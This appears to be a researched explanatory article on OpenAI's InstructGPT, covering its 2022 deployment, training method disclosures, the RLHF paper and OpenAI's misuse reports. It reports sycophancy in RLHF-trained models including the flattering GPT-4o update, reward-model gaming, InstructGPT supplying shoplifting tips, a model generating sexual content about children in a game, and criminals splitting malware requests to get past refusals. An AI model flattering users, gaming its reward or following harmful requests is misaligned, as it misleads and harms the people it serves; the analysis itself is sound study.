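# OpenAI, January to March 2022: InstructGPT becomes the default

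## The January 2022 change of default model on OpenAI's API

On 27 January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT the default model for paying customers of its API. InstructGPT is a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained further on human examples and ratings to follow instructions. GPT-3 writes text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. In the announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the researchers Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike called this the first use in a product of the company's alignment research, which looks for ways to make AI systems do what people want.

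In March, OpenAI published its paper on InstructGPT and an account of how people had misused its models. Between January and March, outsiders were also debating WebGPT, a model that answers questions using a web browser, and the company was preparing to announce the image generator DALL-E 2 in April.

### GPT-3 and the API

OpenAI sells its models through an API, which lets a developer's software send text to OpenAI's computers and get text back. The API opened as a private beta on 11 June 2020. OpenAI (2020) described it as a "text in, text out" service for almost any task in English. The company said it was selling access instead of publishing the models because the revenue would help pay for research, most firms could not run models that large, and it could cut off a customer who did harm, which it could not do once a model was public. Staff reviewed every application before it went live.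 By March 2021, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021), more than 300 applications ran on GPT-3, and the model was producing about 4.5 billion words a day.

The largest GPT-3 model has 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next word in text from filtered web pages, books and the English Wikipedia. This is an awkward basis for a product that people give instructions to. They want a result, but GPT-3 treats an instruction as the beginning of a document and continues it.

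The sample that accompanied OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* makes the difference plain. The prompt (the text that a user sends to the model) asked for an explanation of the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 returned four more requests of the same sort: explain gravity to a six-year-old, then relativity, then the big bang, then evolution. As a prediction this is quite sensible, since a line like that on a web page may well come from a list of similar lines. InstructGPT, given the same prompt, began: "People went to the moon, and they took pictures of what they saw". Leike, who headed alignment research at OpenAI, explained GPT-3's answer in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022): "It's trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage." (Axios reported that GPT-3 might explain gravity and relativity to the child. In the published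 sample it explains nothing at all.)

Developers could work around the problem by putting a few worked examples into the prompt, so that the most likely continuation was the answer they wanted. OpenAI called this "programming" the model, and it took some skill. With InstructGPT, the company tried to let developers get the answer by simply asking for it.

Supervised fine-tuning is further training in which a model learns to imitate chosen example answers, many of them written by labelers, the contractors OpenAI hired to write and judge answers. A reward model is a separate model that learns from the labelers' rankings to predict how highly a person would rate an answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes its own answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used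 an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). OpenAI said the whole procedure took less than 2% of the computation and data that had gone into GPT-3, and for that reason thought of it as drawing out abilities the model already had.

### From beta to default

InstructGPT had been on the API for a year before it became the default. In January 2021 OpenAI released a beta of its first instruction-following model, davinci-instruct-beta ("davinci" was OpenAI's name for the largest GPT-3). According to OpenAI's *InstructGPT Model Card* (2022), a short data sheet on the model, this early version was trained with supervised learning on part of the labelers' demonstrations, without reinforcement learning.

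The beta also gave OpenAI data for training later models. Customers did not often send plain instructions to the regular GPT-3, so the labelers had to write the first ones themselves. Once an instruction-following model was available in the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out prompts, customers typed real requests into it. OpenAI removed personal details from these requests before training on them, and it informed Playground users through a recurring notice that their requests could be used this way.

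Leike told VentureBeat that about half of the API's traffic already went through InstructGPT by the time of the switch. OpenAI supplied this figure without a breakdown, so it could reflect a few large customers as easily as a general preference. Still, half is a large share given that GPT-3 was the default and customers had to choose InstructGPT deliberately. This suggests that customers were already moving to InstructGPT before the January change.

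On 27 January, OpenAI said that the new models followed instructions much better than GPT-3, invented facts less often and produced toxic text slightly less often. It also said that labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. Lowe and Leike wrote that none of this required a compromise on GPT-3's capabilities. Later in the same post, they qualified this by describing an "alignment tax", a loss of performance on other tasks that comes with training a model to do what people want, and a change to the training that kept the loss small. Jeremy Kahn (2022), Fortune's AI editor, reported in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”* that Leike had said more plainly in an interview that InstructGPT did not do quite as well as GPT-3 on some academic benchmarks.

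OpenAI acknowledged many faults in the models when it announced the change. It said they were "far from fully aligned or fully safe". They still made things up and wrote toxic, sexual or violent text, sometimes without being asked. They were trained on instructions in English, and OpenAI acknowledged a bias toward the values of English-speaking people. A model that follows instructions will also follow harmful ones, and OpenAI said that getting models to refuse these reliably was an open problem. In a footnote, OpenAI added that InstructGPT did not significantly improve on GPT-3 on several measures of harm, including violent content and the denigration of protected groups, though both models had low rates.

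OpenAI therefore kept the safeguards it had built for the old default, GPT-3. It continued to review applications before launch, offer filters that flag unsafe text, and monitor for misuse. It had reviewed applications since the API opened, and the content filter was in place by March 2021. Customers could still select GPT-3.

### Reception

The coverage was friendly and relied heavily on interviews with OpenAI staff. Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, told VentureBeat that "the safer, more aligned models" were also doing better in the market, and that further work on alignment would keep increasing what the company's neural networks could do. Kahn similarly thought that businesses care more about a trustworthy model than about the last few points on an academic test.

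The traffic figure supports part of Sutskever's argument, since customers did choose InstructGPT. But they chose a model that followed instructions, with modest gains in safety, and OpenAI's model card names its readiness to follow harmful instructions as perhaps its greatest limitation relative to GPT-3. InstructGPT's popularity is good evidence that customers want a model that does what they ask, but it is little help in judging whether they would also prefer one that refused some of their requests.

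Connor Leahy, a co-founder of the open research group EleutherAI who was not involved in the work, told VentureBeat that the result "really shows how far RLHF has come". He said it was among the first uses of the technique in a consumer-facing product and that RLHF would probably become a standard method. But VentureBeat pointed out that people of different backgrounds disagree about what counts as toxic, and that OpenAI had not investigated what biases its labelers might have introduced into the training.

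Some confusion about the product began on the first day. Kahn wrote that InstructGPT was much smaller than GPT-3, with about 1.5 billion parameters. That figure roughly fits only the smallest of the three sizes listed in OpenAI's model card; the largest has 175 billion. A more consequential mistake, about the training method, already appears in Leahy's comment and lasted for most of the year.

### Which models customers received

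In footnote B of the January post, OpenAI said that the models deployed on the API were updated versions of the InstructGPT models, trained on the same human feedback data with a "similar but slightly different" method that a forthcoming publication would describe. The model card has nearly the same sentence. The main text of the post implied that RLHF had produced the deployed models. In it, Lowe and Leike wrote that OpenAI used RLHF, explained the steps, reported how "the resulting InstructGPT models" performed, and announced that "these InstructGPT models" were now the default, with the footnote marked at that last point.

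OpenAI described the training method late in 2022, in a "model index for researchers" on its documentation site. The company listed text-davinci-001, the large Instruct model from January, and the smaller text-curie-001 and text-babbage-001 under a method called FeedME. FeedME is supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations by labelers and on model answers that labelers had rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality.

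FeedME and RLHF both depend on human judgment, but under RLHF a model learns from new answers it writes throughout training, guided by a reward model, while under FeedME it copies a fixed collection of good answers. How much the results differ depends on where those answers came from. Asked about this, Leike said that the top-rated answers came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few, if any, from base models, which have had no instruction training. If some of the earlier models had been through RLHF, a FeedME model would have indirectly picked up some of RLHF's effects. OpenAI did not specify how it had trained the earlier models.

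By then customers had a newer model, text-davinci-002, which OpenAI released on 15 March 2022 along with features for inserting text into the middle of a passage and editing a passage on instruction. The forum thread *Edit, Insert, and Completions in GPT-3* records the date. In the announcement OpenAI called the model the latest version of GPT-3, kept the price the same and did not discuss how it had trained the model. A staff member added in the discussion under OpenAI's *Introducing Insert and Edits Capabilities* that the training data ran to June 2021, which was why the model had more information about Covid. The model index later listed text-davinci-002 under FeedME as well, and introduced the name GPT-3.5 for the model's generation. Researchers who had compared text-davinci-002 with the original GPT-3 to isolate the effect of instruction training had unknowingly changed the underlying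 model too.

The first model in the main Instruct line trained with PPO was text-davinci-003, which OpenAI released on 28 November 2022, ten months after the post that described the technique. *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, by Scale, a data company that had supplied some of OpenAI's labelers, cited the model index and called text-davinci-003 a "true" RLHF model, unlike its predecessor. According to The Decoder's *GPT-3.5*, Leike cautioned that basically all the limitations from the earlier post still applied, though he hoped in milder form.

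| Model | On the API from | Training method, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| davinci-instruct-beta | January 2021 | Supervised learning on labelers' demonstrations |
| text-davinci-001 | January 2022 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-002 | March 2022 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-003 | November 2022 | RLHF with PPO |

### The dispute over what OpenAI disclosed

In the meantime, many researchers believed that text-davinci-002 had been trained with RLHF. The best-documented case is an essay on LessWrong, a forum with much discussion of AI safety. Its author had noticed that text-davinci-002 tended to give a narrow set of answers where GPT-3 gave varied ones, a pattern known as mode collapse, and blamed RLHF in the title. For months the author discussed the model's odd behavior with dozens of people, none of whom disputed that it had been trained with RLHF. When several well-placed sources explained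 that OpenAI had not used RLHF on this model, the author changed the title, published a correction and apologized for helping to spread the error. The observations were still valid, but their cause was unknown again. RLHF remained a possible cause of mode collapse in other models, since similar behavior had appeared in some that were trained with it.

Much of the confusion came from the shared name. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the research paper that OpenAI submitted to a public archive on 4 March 2022, uses "InstructGPT" for the models trained with reinforcement learning, but on the API the name covered models trained without it.

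In 2025 a LessWrong commenter accused OpenAI of lying. The commenter had long thought the company deceitful in business but honest about its research, and called this a definitive counterexample. Another participant disagreed, saying that OpenAI had never explicitly stated that text-davinci-002 was the model from the paper. This person added that anyone not reading very carefully could easily believe it was, and that the company had done little to correct the belief, although individual researchers had. The first commenter then asked for the name of one person who got it right between the January announcement and the model index. By then the commenter had softened the accusation to lying "or at the very least" being extremely misleading for ten months of 2022.

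The January documents make it hard to argue that OpenAI "lied". Footnote B and the model card both disclosed from the start that the deployed models differed from the ones in the paper, and a company trying to hide this would have left it out. But "slightly different" was a poor description of a method without any reinforcement learning, and the promised details took most of a year to appear. The reply on LessWrong seems about right, though a little gentle.

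The test results in the January announcement belong to the RLHF models. OpenAI reported no separate results there for the versions that customers were getting, which may well have been as good or better. The claim to have put alignment research into a product also needs qualifying. The earlier work that Lowe and Leike cited for it included a 2017 paper on deep reinforcement learning from human preferences, but the model that became the default in January 2022 was trained with human feedback and without reinforcement learning, at least in the final stage.

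### Retirement

The Instruct models lasted less than two years after the switch. In July 2023, OpenAI announced in *GPT-4 API general availability* that it would retire them. Chat models by then accounted for 97% of GPT usage on the API. According to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of discontinued models, text-davinci-001, 002 and 003 shut down on 4 January 2024, along with the original GPT-3 models. A commenter on the LessWrong correction had proposed systematically comparing davinci, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 to see what each training method does, but nobody has been able to do this on the public API since the shutdown.

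OpenAI offered gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as the replacement and described it as an "InstructGPT-style" model trained similarly to text-davinci-003. It scheduled that model for shutdown too, on 28 September 2026. By November 2026, OpenAI's list of upcoming retirements no longer included any Instruct models.

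## How InstructGPT was trained and tested: the March 2022 paper

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, published five weeks after InstructGPT became the default, describes in full how Long Ouyang and 19 co-authors trained and tested the RLHF models. These were not the models on the API. OpenAI researchers had already used RLHF to train models that summarize text. In this paper, they applied it to nearly everything customers asked for, from brainstorming to rewriting emails.

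### The three training steps

For the first step, supervised fine-tuning on labelers' demonstrations, the researchers had 12,725 training prompts. Labelers wrote 11,295 of them, and 1,430 came from customers. There were fewer distinct instructions than prompts, because the researchers often made several prompts from one instruction by attaching different worked examples to it.

After one pass through this data, the model was getting worse at predicting demonstrations it had not seen, which is normally a sign to stop training. The researchers continued to 16 passes because people's ratings of the answers kept improving.

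The second step was the reward model, with 33,207 training prompts, about 80% of them from customers. For each prompt, a labeler ranked between four and nine answers written by models. Ranking K answers yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. The reward model reads a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single number, r(x, y). Its training loss for one prompt is the average over all the pairs:

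loss = − average of log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

Here y_w is the answer the labeler ranked higher and y_l the one ranked lower. The function σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)) turns the difference between their rewards into a predicted probability that a labeler would prefer y_w. If the reward model scores y_w 1 point above y_l in one of the 6 pairs, the predicted probability is σ(1), or about 73%, and the loss for that pair is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If it scores y_w 1 point below y_l, the probability is about 27% and the loss is about 1.31. Training lowers the loss, which moves the scores toward the labelers' order.

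Only differences between rewards matter in this formula, so the zero point is arbitrary. The researchers set it so that the labelers' demonstrations scored zero on average. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters for every size of InstructGPT, because a 175-billion-parameter one took much more computing power to run and its training could be unstable.

The third step, reinforcement learning with PPO, used 31,144 prompts, all from customers, with no human labels. The model wrote about 256,000 answers in the course of it, or roughly eight per prompt. The quantity that the training tries to make as large as possible is:

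objective = E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ] + γ E[ log π(z) ]

E means an average, π is the model in training, and π₀ is the supervised model it started from. The notation π(y|x) means the probability the model gives to answer y after prompt x.

The term with β penalizes drift from the supervised model, because the reward model only approximates the labelers, and a language model trained too hard against it can learn to produce answers that score well without being good. If the new model gives each token (a word or piece of a word) in a 100-token answer twice the probability that the supervised model did, the log of the ratio is 100 × 0.693, or about 69. The researchers set β to 0.02, which makes the penalty about 1.39. To offset that penalty, the answer's reward must exceed an ordinary answer's by the same amount, which corresponds to a predicted 80% chance that labelers would prefer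 it.

The last term mixes in GPT-3's original training. It rewards the model for still predicting z well, where z is a passage from GPT-3's training text. The researchers added this term, with a weight γ of 27.8, to limit the alignment tax. In the paper, "InstructGPT" normally means the models trained with this term.

Training the largest InstructGPT this way took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 4.9 for the supervised model and 3,640 for GPT-3 itself. A petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day. The researchers concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending on aligning existing models was then more cost-effective than spending on larger ones.

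### What labelers preferred

In the main test, labelers compared the models' outputs on prompts from customers whose data the researchers had kept out of training. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, plus or minus 3 percentage points.

GPT-3 was at a disadvantage here, because customers had written these prompts for a model that follows instructions. So the researchers also tested GPT-3 with a prefix of worked examples that prompted it to follow instructions. Ryan Lowe and Diogo Almeida each spent an hour looking for the best prefix, and Almeida found the better one. Against this prompted GPT-3, InstructGPT's share fell to 71%. The results were much the same on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. A 71% share is still large, and it is the fairer figure for developers who already knew how to prompt GPT-3.

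OpenAI trained three sizes of InstructGPT, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. As the January announcement had reported, labelers preferred even the smallest model's outputs to those of the full GPT-3. They did so because the smallest model attempted the task in the prompt, but it was not more capable in general. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a passage, it got 55% right and the full GPT-3 got 78%.

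Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT to the supervised model of the same size about 73% of the time. This is the paper's best evidence that the second and third steps, which added reinforcement learning, were worth the added work.

The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of academic language tasks rewritten as instructions. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. The reason seems to be that academic collections are full of tasks that are easy to score, such as classification and question answering, while customers mostly wanted open-ended writing and brainstorming, which made up about 57% of their prompts. Classification and question answering made up only about 18%.

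### Truthfulness, toxicity and bias

Some prompts supply a text to work from, such as an article to summarize. On these prompts, labelers found invented information in 21% of InstructGPT's answers and 41% of GPT-3's. This result is fairly firm, since labelers can check an answer against the text.

The evidence on general truthfulness is weaker and best supports a claim of small gains. In the introduction, the researchers wrote that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers "about twice as often" as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. In the results section, they called the gains in human evaluations "small but significant". The larger claim fits the automatic scores, which a specially trained model assigns. By those scores, the share of truthful and informative answers from the largest model rose from 25% to 69% with one prompt format, from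 23% to 49% with another and from 24% to 32% with a third. But in the acknowledgements, the researchers thanked Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, two of the benchmark's creators, for pointing out that the automatic scores overstated the gains. When *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* appeared at the NeurIPS machine learning conference later that year, they had changed "about twice as often" in the introduction to "more often".

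The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT was an exception, scoring slightly worse on TruthfulQA in the human ratings than GPT-3 of the same size. Labelers preferred this model's answers to those of the full-size GPT-3, so training can produce answers that labelers like better without making them more truthful.

For toxicity, the researchers had the models complete sentences from a public dataset, RealToxicityPrompts, and ran the results through Perspective, an automatic toxicity rater. They did this with no instruction, with an instruction to be polite and respectful, and with an instruction to be as biased and offensive as possible. The average scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, where higher is more toxic, were:

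| Instruction | GPT-3 | Supervised model | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Be offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 only when instructed to avoid toxic output. With no such instruction it was no better, and when instructed to be toxic it was considerably worse. It had become more obedient, whichever kind of output was requested. The supervised model was no more toxic than GPT-3 when instructed to be toxic, which suggests that the extra compliance came mostly from the reinforcement learning. The January announcement's claim that InstructGPT was slightly less toxic therefore holds only when the instruction asks for non-toxic output.

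Bias did not improve. The researchers showed the models pairs of sentences that differ only in a detail such as a pronoun or a name, and measured how evenly each model divided its probability between the two. An even split scores 1 bit, and an 80–20 split scores about 0.72. On the Winogender dataset, GPT-3 averaged 0.735 and InstructGPT 0.737. When the instruction asked for respect, InstructGPT's score fell to 0.696 while GPT-3's rose to 0.796, so InstructGPT was more biased by this measure. The measure is crude because it records how sure a model is of its choice, whether or not the choice matches a stereotype. The researchers could find no clear pattern in the direction of the models' preferences.

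InstructGPT readily followed harmful instructions because OpenAI told the labelers who ranked answers for its reward model to put helpfulness to the user first. In the final evaluation, OpenAI told labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". The researchers explained that training on those priorities would have meant teaching the model to refuse, and that the right refusals differ from one application to another. A model might also learn to refuse harmless requests. Because of these difficulties, InstructGPT was not taught to refuse harmful ones. In one sample, which the researchers picked to illustrate the problem, the prompt asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. GPT-3 continued with more questions, and InstructGPT gave a paragraph of tips.

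The switch in priorities probably made little difference to the 85% figure, even though it meant InstructGPT was judged by a standard it had not trained on. Labelers had marked only about 7% of the reward model's training prompts as sensitive, and on an ordinary request the helpful answer and the harmless answer are usually the same.

### The alignment tax

The researchers worried about the alignment tax because, if alignment makes a model worse at useful tasks, people will have an incentive to use the unaligned one. They used the γ term in the objective to counter this. The scores below are for the 175-billion-parameter models, without worked examples in the prompt.

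| Test | GPT-3 | PPO alone | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading and reasoning) | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| SQuAD v2 (reading comprehension) | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| French-to-English translation | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

The remedy recovered most of the loss on SQuAD and translation and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, but it recovered very little on DROP. When the prompt included worked examples, InstructGPT matched GPT-3 on SQuAD and came within 2 points of it on DROP. However, InstructGPT's attraction was that customers no longer needed to supply worked examples. OpenAI's statement in January that it had not had to compromise on GPT-3's capabilities was therefore too strong, though "low tax" is a reasonable description of most of these results.

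The researchers also tried a simpler fix, raising the drift penalty on the smallest model to a hundred times its usual strength. This did not fully restore the lost scores on DROP and SQuAD, and the reward fell sharply. But mixing in the old text roughly doubled the training time, and the researchers acknowledged that it could bring back undesirable behavior found in that text.

### Whose preferences

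Under the heading "Who are we aligning to?", the researchers listed the people whose judgment had shaped the model. They were careful not to say they had aligned GPT-3 with human values.

About 40 contractors, hired through the freelance site Upwork and through Scale, did the labeling. Most were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. Nineteen answered a voluntary survey: 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, about three quarters were under 35, and none was 65 or older. Most of the 19 said the pay was fair. OpenAI did not disclose the pay or release the data or code that outsiders would need to repeat the work.

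The contractors' judgments also reflected the researchers' preferences. OpenAI picked contractors partly for how often they agreed with its researchers about rankings and sensitive content, wrote their instructions, and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. InstructGPT tended to hedge, even declining to predict what happens to a pumpkin hit by a cannonball. The researchers suspected it did so because their instructions told the contractors to reward humility about what one knows.

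Customers also had influence, because the model practiced on their prompts. For most of the project, these customers came from a waiting list that had started with OpenAI employees' contacts. A customer's interests can also differ from those of the people who use its product. The researchers gave the example of a company that wants a model to keep users on its platform for as long as possible.

Even within this small group, labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. To limit costs, the researchers usually had only one person judge each comparison, so the data rarely show where people disagreed. The reward model averages these disagreements. If 60% of labelers would choose one answer and 40% another, it learns to score the first about 0.4 higher, and PPO then trains the language model to favor that answer for everybody. The researchers acknowledged this problem and wrote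 that when a text affects a minority group, for example, the views of that group's members might deserve more weight.

The researchers ran two experiments to address the concern about a narrow group of labelers. First, they hired more labelers from the same companies, without giving them the screening test. The new labelers, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original labelers. The researchers also divided their labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted the choices of the excluded group 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for labelers whose data they had been trained on.

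This is good evidence that InstructGPT had not just learned the quirks of 40 individuals. It is much weaker evidence about the wider public, because the new labelers came from the same labor pool and were comparing InstructGPT with GPT-3, which often failed to attempt the task at all. People with very different values can agree that an answer is better than a non-answer. Finding out whose values a model follows would require comparing two competent answers to a question on which people disagree, and the researchers left that for later work. They did not claim that labelers, customers or they themselves were the right source of preferences, and they thought it impossible to train one system that suits everyone.

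### Later findings on human approval

Researchers have since studied sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, as a risk of training on human approval. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five AI assistants they tested. In existing preference data, an answer was more likely to be preferred if it matched the user's views, and people and reward models sometimes rated a well-written sycophantic answer above a correct one.

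In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explain how a modest bias of this kind can grow. If answers that endorse a user's mistake are overrepresented among the highest-scoring ones, training harder on the score makes them more common. They found that publicly available reward models gave higher average scores to agreement than to correction on roughly 30–40% of the test prompts containing a user's error. They also conjecture that the bias is worst when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. If so, InstructGPT had some protection, because its labelers mostly rated answers to other people's prompts.

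OpenAI later began to use ratings from users. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its combined changes probably weakened the main reward signal that had held sycophancy in check. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test among its launch checks and released the update because users in a trial liked it. It began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished. Lowe, who had co-led the InstructGPT work and since left the company, called including thumbs-up data at all "risky", as quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*.

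Human feedback does not always favor flattery, however. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three sets of human preference data and found that people chose the more agreeable of two answers only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, by margins of 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the margin was 23.4 points in votes from an open website where people compare chatbots, and slightly negative in a dataset that researchers had designed to capture diverse values. The effect of training on approval seems to depend a good deal on who gives the approval and what they are asked to judge.

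## What OpenAI reported in March 2022 about safety and misuse

On 3 March 2022, the day before it submitted the InstructGPT paper, OpenAI published *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*, which described how people had used and misused its models since the API opened. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's head of policy research, and seven colleagues wrote it for other AI developers. Their main lesson was that the misuse they caught often differed from the misuse they had feared most.

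### How OpenAI released its models

OpenAI first let a few people use a model, watched what they did with it, and widened access as its staff became more confident. Before a release, the staff analyzed the risks, partly through safety tests and red teaming, in which people try to make a system produce harmful results. GPT-3 and the InstructGPT models began as private betas. When customers wanted to do something new, such as generate long texts, OpenAI first ran a pilot with a few of them. It reviewed what each customer planned to build and capped how much text a customer could generate and how fast. The staff also reviewed safety incidents and major launches afterward to learn from them.

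By March 2022, OpenAI trusted its misuse detection enough to have ended the API's waiting list. Brundage and his colleagues believed their approach had reduced harm compared with a more hands-off one. This is plausible, but they gave no figures. They admitted OpenAI had been slow to deal with some misuse because it had no clear policy on it. They thought their lessons were most relevant to companies that sell access through an API.

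### The misuse OpenAI found

OpenAI had prepared above all for influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion, and had studied the risk since 2018. It first designed its rules and detection systems around dangers that researchers had predicted, such as misleading political text from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, its code-writing model. OpenAI stopped "hundreds of actors" who were trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes. Its two examples were spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. It had not anticipated some of the misuses and had expected others to be rarer.

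OpenAI limited the length of the text that GPT-3 could produce because past influence operations had involved people writing long misleading articles. A pilot of longer outputs then showed that the limits had little effect on how often customers broke the rules. The staff came to think that short posts drawing attention to misleading content written elsewhere might be the greater risk. They did not disclose how many customers took part or how they counted violations. If OpenAI chose customers it already trusted, the limits could still have reduced violations by other customers.

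The account of misuse also gives few numbers. OpenAI did not divide the hundreds of actors by type, estimate how many others it had missed, or explain how it found them, so it is hard to know whether influence operations were rare or just well hidden. They are harder to detect than racist stories, which can be recognized from the text alone, because a misleading political post looks much like an honest one and the people behind it try not to be found. The cases OpenAI found probably overrepresented misuse that is easy to spot. Near the end of the account, Brundage and his colleagues asked what kinds of incidents they might still be failing to detect.

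OpenAI's March 2022 report also left out a large episode that the company already knew about. Steven Adler, one of the report's eight authors and a former head of product safety at OpenAI, described it in a 2025 New York Times essay, which DT Next reprinted as *Moral hazard*. In the spring of 2021, his team found that a prominent customer's text-based role-playing game, which used OpenAI's model to write interactive stories, was producing sexual fantasies, some of them about children or violent abductions. Sometimes the player started it and sometimes the model did. One analysis classed more than 30% of players' conversations as explicitly lewd. Adler also told WIRED about the episode, according to GMX's *Former OpenAI product safety lead concerned about ChatGPT introducing erotic content*. After months of debate, OpenAI prohibited erotic uses.

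The 30% figure describes one game and cannot be extended to the whole API. Still, this was a serious case of the misuse that the March post was about, and the post did not mention it. The post refers to erotic content only in a list of things OpenAI's filters detect and in a footnote, as an example of output that staff had found to be correlated with misuse.

Adler wrote his essay because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. Adler wanted evidence that the risks to users' mental health had gone down. OpenAI abandoned the plan in March 2026. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) cites worries among investors and staff, and an error rate above 10% in predicting users' ages.

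### Later reports on misuse

In the March post, OpenAI said it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents that year. Its regular public reports on misuse began almost two years later, in February 2024. According to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks by October 2025.

The 2025 and 2026 reports consist mainly of case studies of organized scammers, hackers and influence operations. In June 2025, OpenAI described ten cases, including comment spam apparently from the Philippines, deceptive employment schemes, and a scam, likely from Cambodia, that offered victims pay for trivial tasks. The October 2025 report describes Russian-speaking criminals who tried to get malware from ChatGPT. It refused to write the malware outright, so they asked for harmless-looking pieces of code that they could assemble themselves. OpenAI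 found no evidence that its models gave these criminals abilities they could not have gotten elsewhere.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) described a network, very likely in Cambodia, that posed as a dating agency for Indonesian men. An automated chatbot greeted the targets as a flirtatious receptionist, and human scammers using ChatGPT then pressed them for larger and larger payments. The scammers' messages suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this.

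OpenAI has also rated how far material from influence operations spread. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two campaigns the lowest rating, Category One, because their posts stayed on one platform and attracted almost nobody. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, 2026) places a Russian campaign built around a fake research institute at the lower end of Category Three, because it appeared on several platforms and showed some signs of a real audience.

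These cases partly support the suspicion about short posts. Both China-linked campaigns asked ChatGPT for short comments, as did a Russia-linked network in the February report. But short comments alone seem to accomplish little. OpenAI noted that some posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, and thought the posting account's popularity was a more likely cause than the use of AI. Long articles did better in an Iranian operation that Antoniuk (2026) covered in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. Its operators polished articles with ChatGPT and placed nearly 100 of them in about a dozen outlets under the names of seven invented journalists. One of those outlets had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators' social media comments went largely unnoticed.

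These reports explain far more about how misuse works than the March post did, but they don't show how common it is. OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, and a single network can include many accounts. The October 2025 report comes closest to giving a rate. It estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to run them, but gives only that ratio. Adler has asked for regular figures on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter, similar to the safety data that YouTube, Meta and Reddit publish. In 2025, OpenAI released some figures on suicidal thoughts and psychosis among ChatGPT's users, but Adler complained that without earlier figures nobody could tell whether things were improving.

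### Safety tests, classifiers and training data

Researchers usually measure a model's safety with public sets of test questions, but OpenAI found that these poorly matched what it saw on the API. Some tests were too narrow, such as those measuring only gender bias about occupations, while others grouped every sort of harm as "toxicity". Customers mostly have models write text, but many tests used multiple-choice questions or prompts unlike those customers send. The tests often did not account for the context in which a text would appear, or test whether a model obeys an instruction meant to keep it safe.

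The InstructGPT paper, submitted the next day, has some of the same weaknesses. The Winogender benchmark covers only gender and occupations, and the toxicity test used unfinished sentences instead of typical customer requests.

OpenAI responded by developing its own measures of toxicity and its own classifiers, models that detect erotic content, hate speech, violence, harassment and self-harm. It used the classifiers to check what its models wrote and to remove such material from the text on which it trained new models. It used the toxicity measures to see what difference the filtering made.

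Brundage and his colleagues wrote that OpenAI first regarded GPT-3 as "an internal research artifact rather than a production system" and filtered its training data less aggressively than it otherwise might have. The admission is useful because the InstructGPT models that customers were receiving in March 2022 started from GPT-3 and its data.

Filtering has costs too. OpenAI acknowledged that the categories are hard to define and that removing text can introduce new biases.

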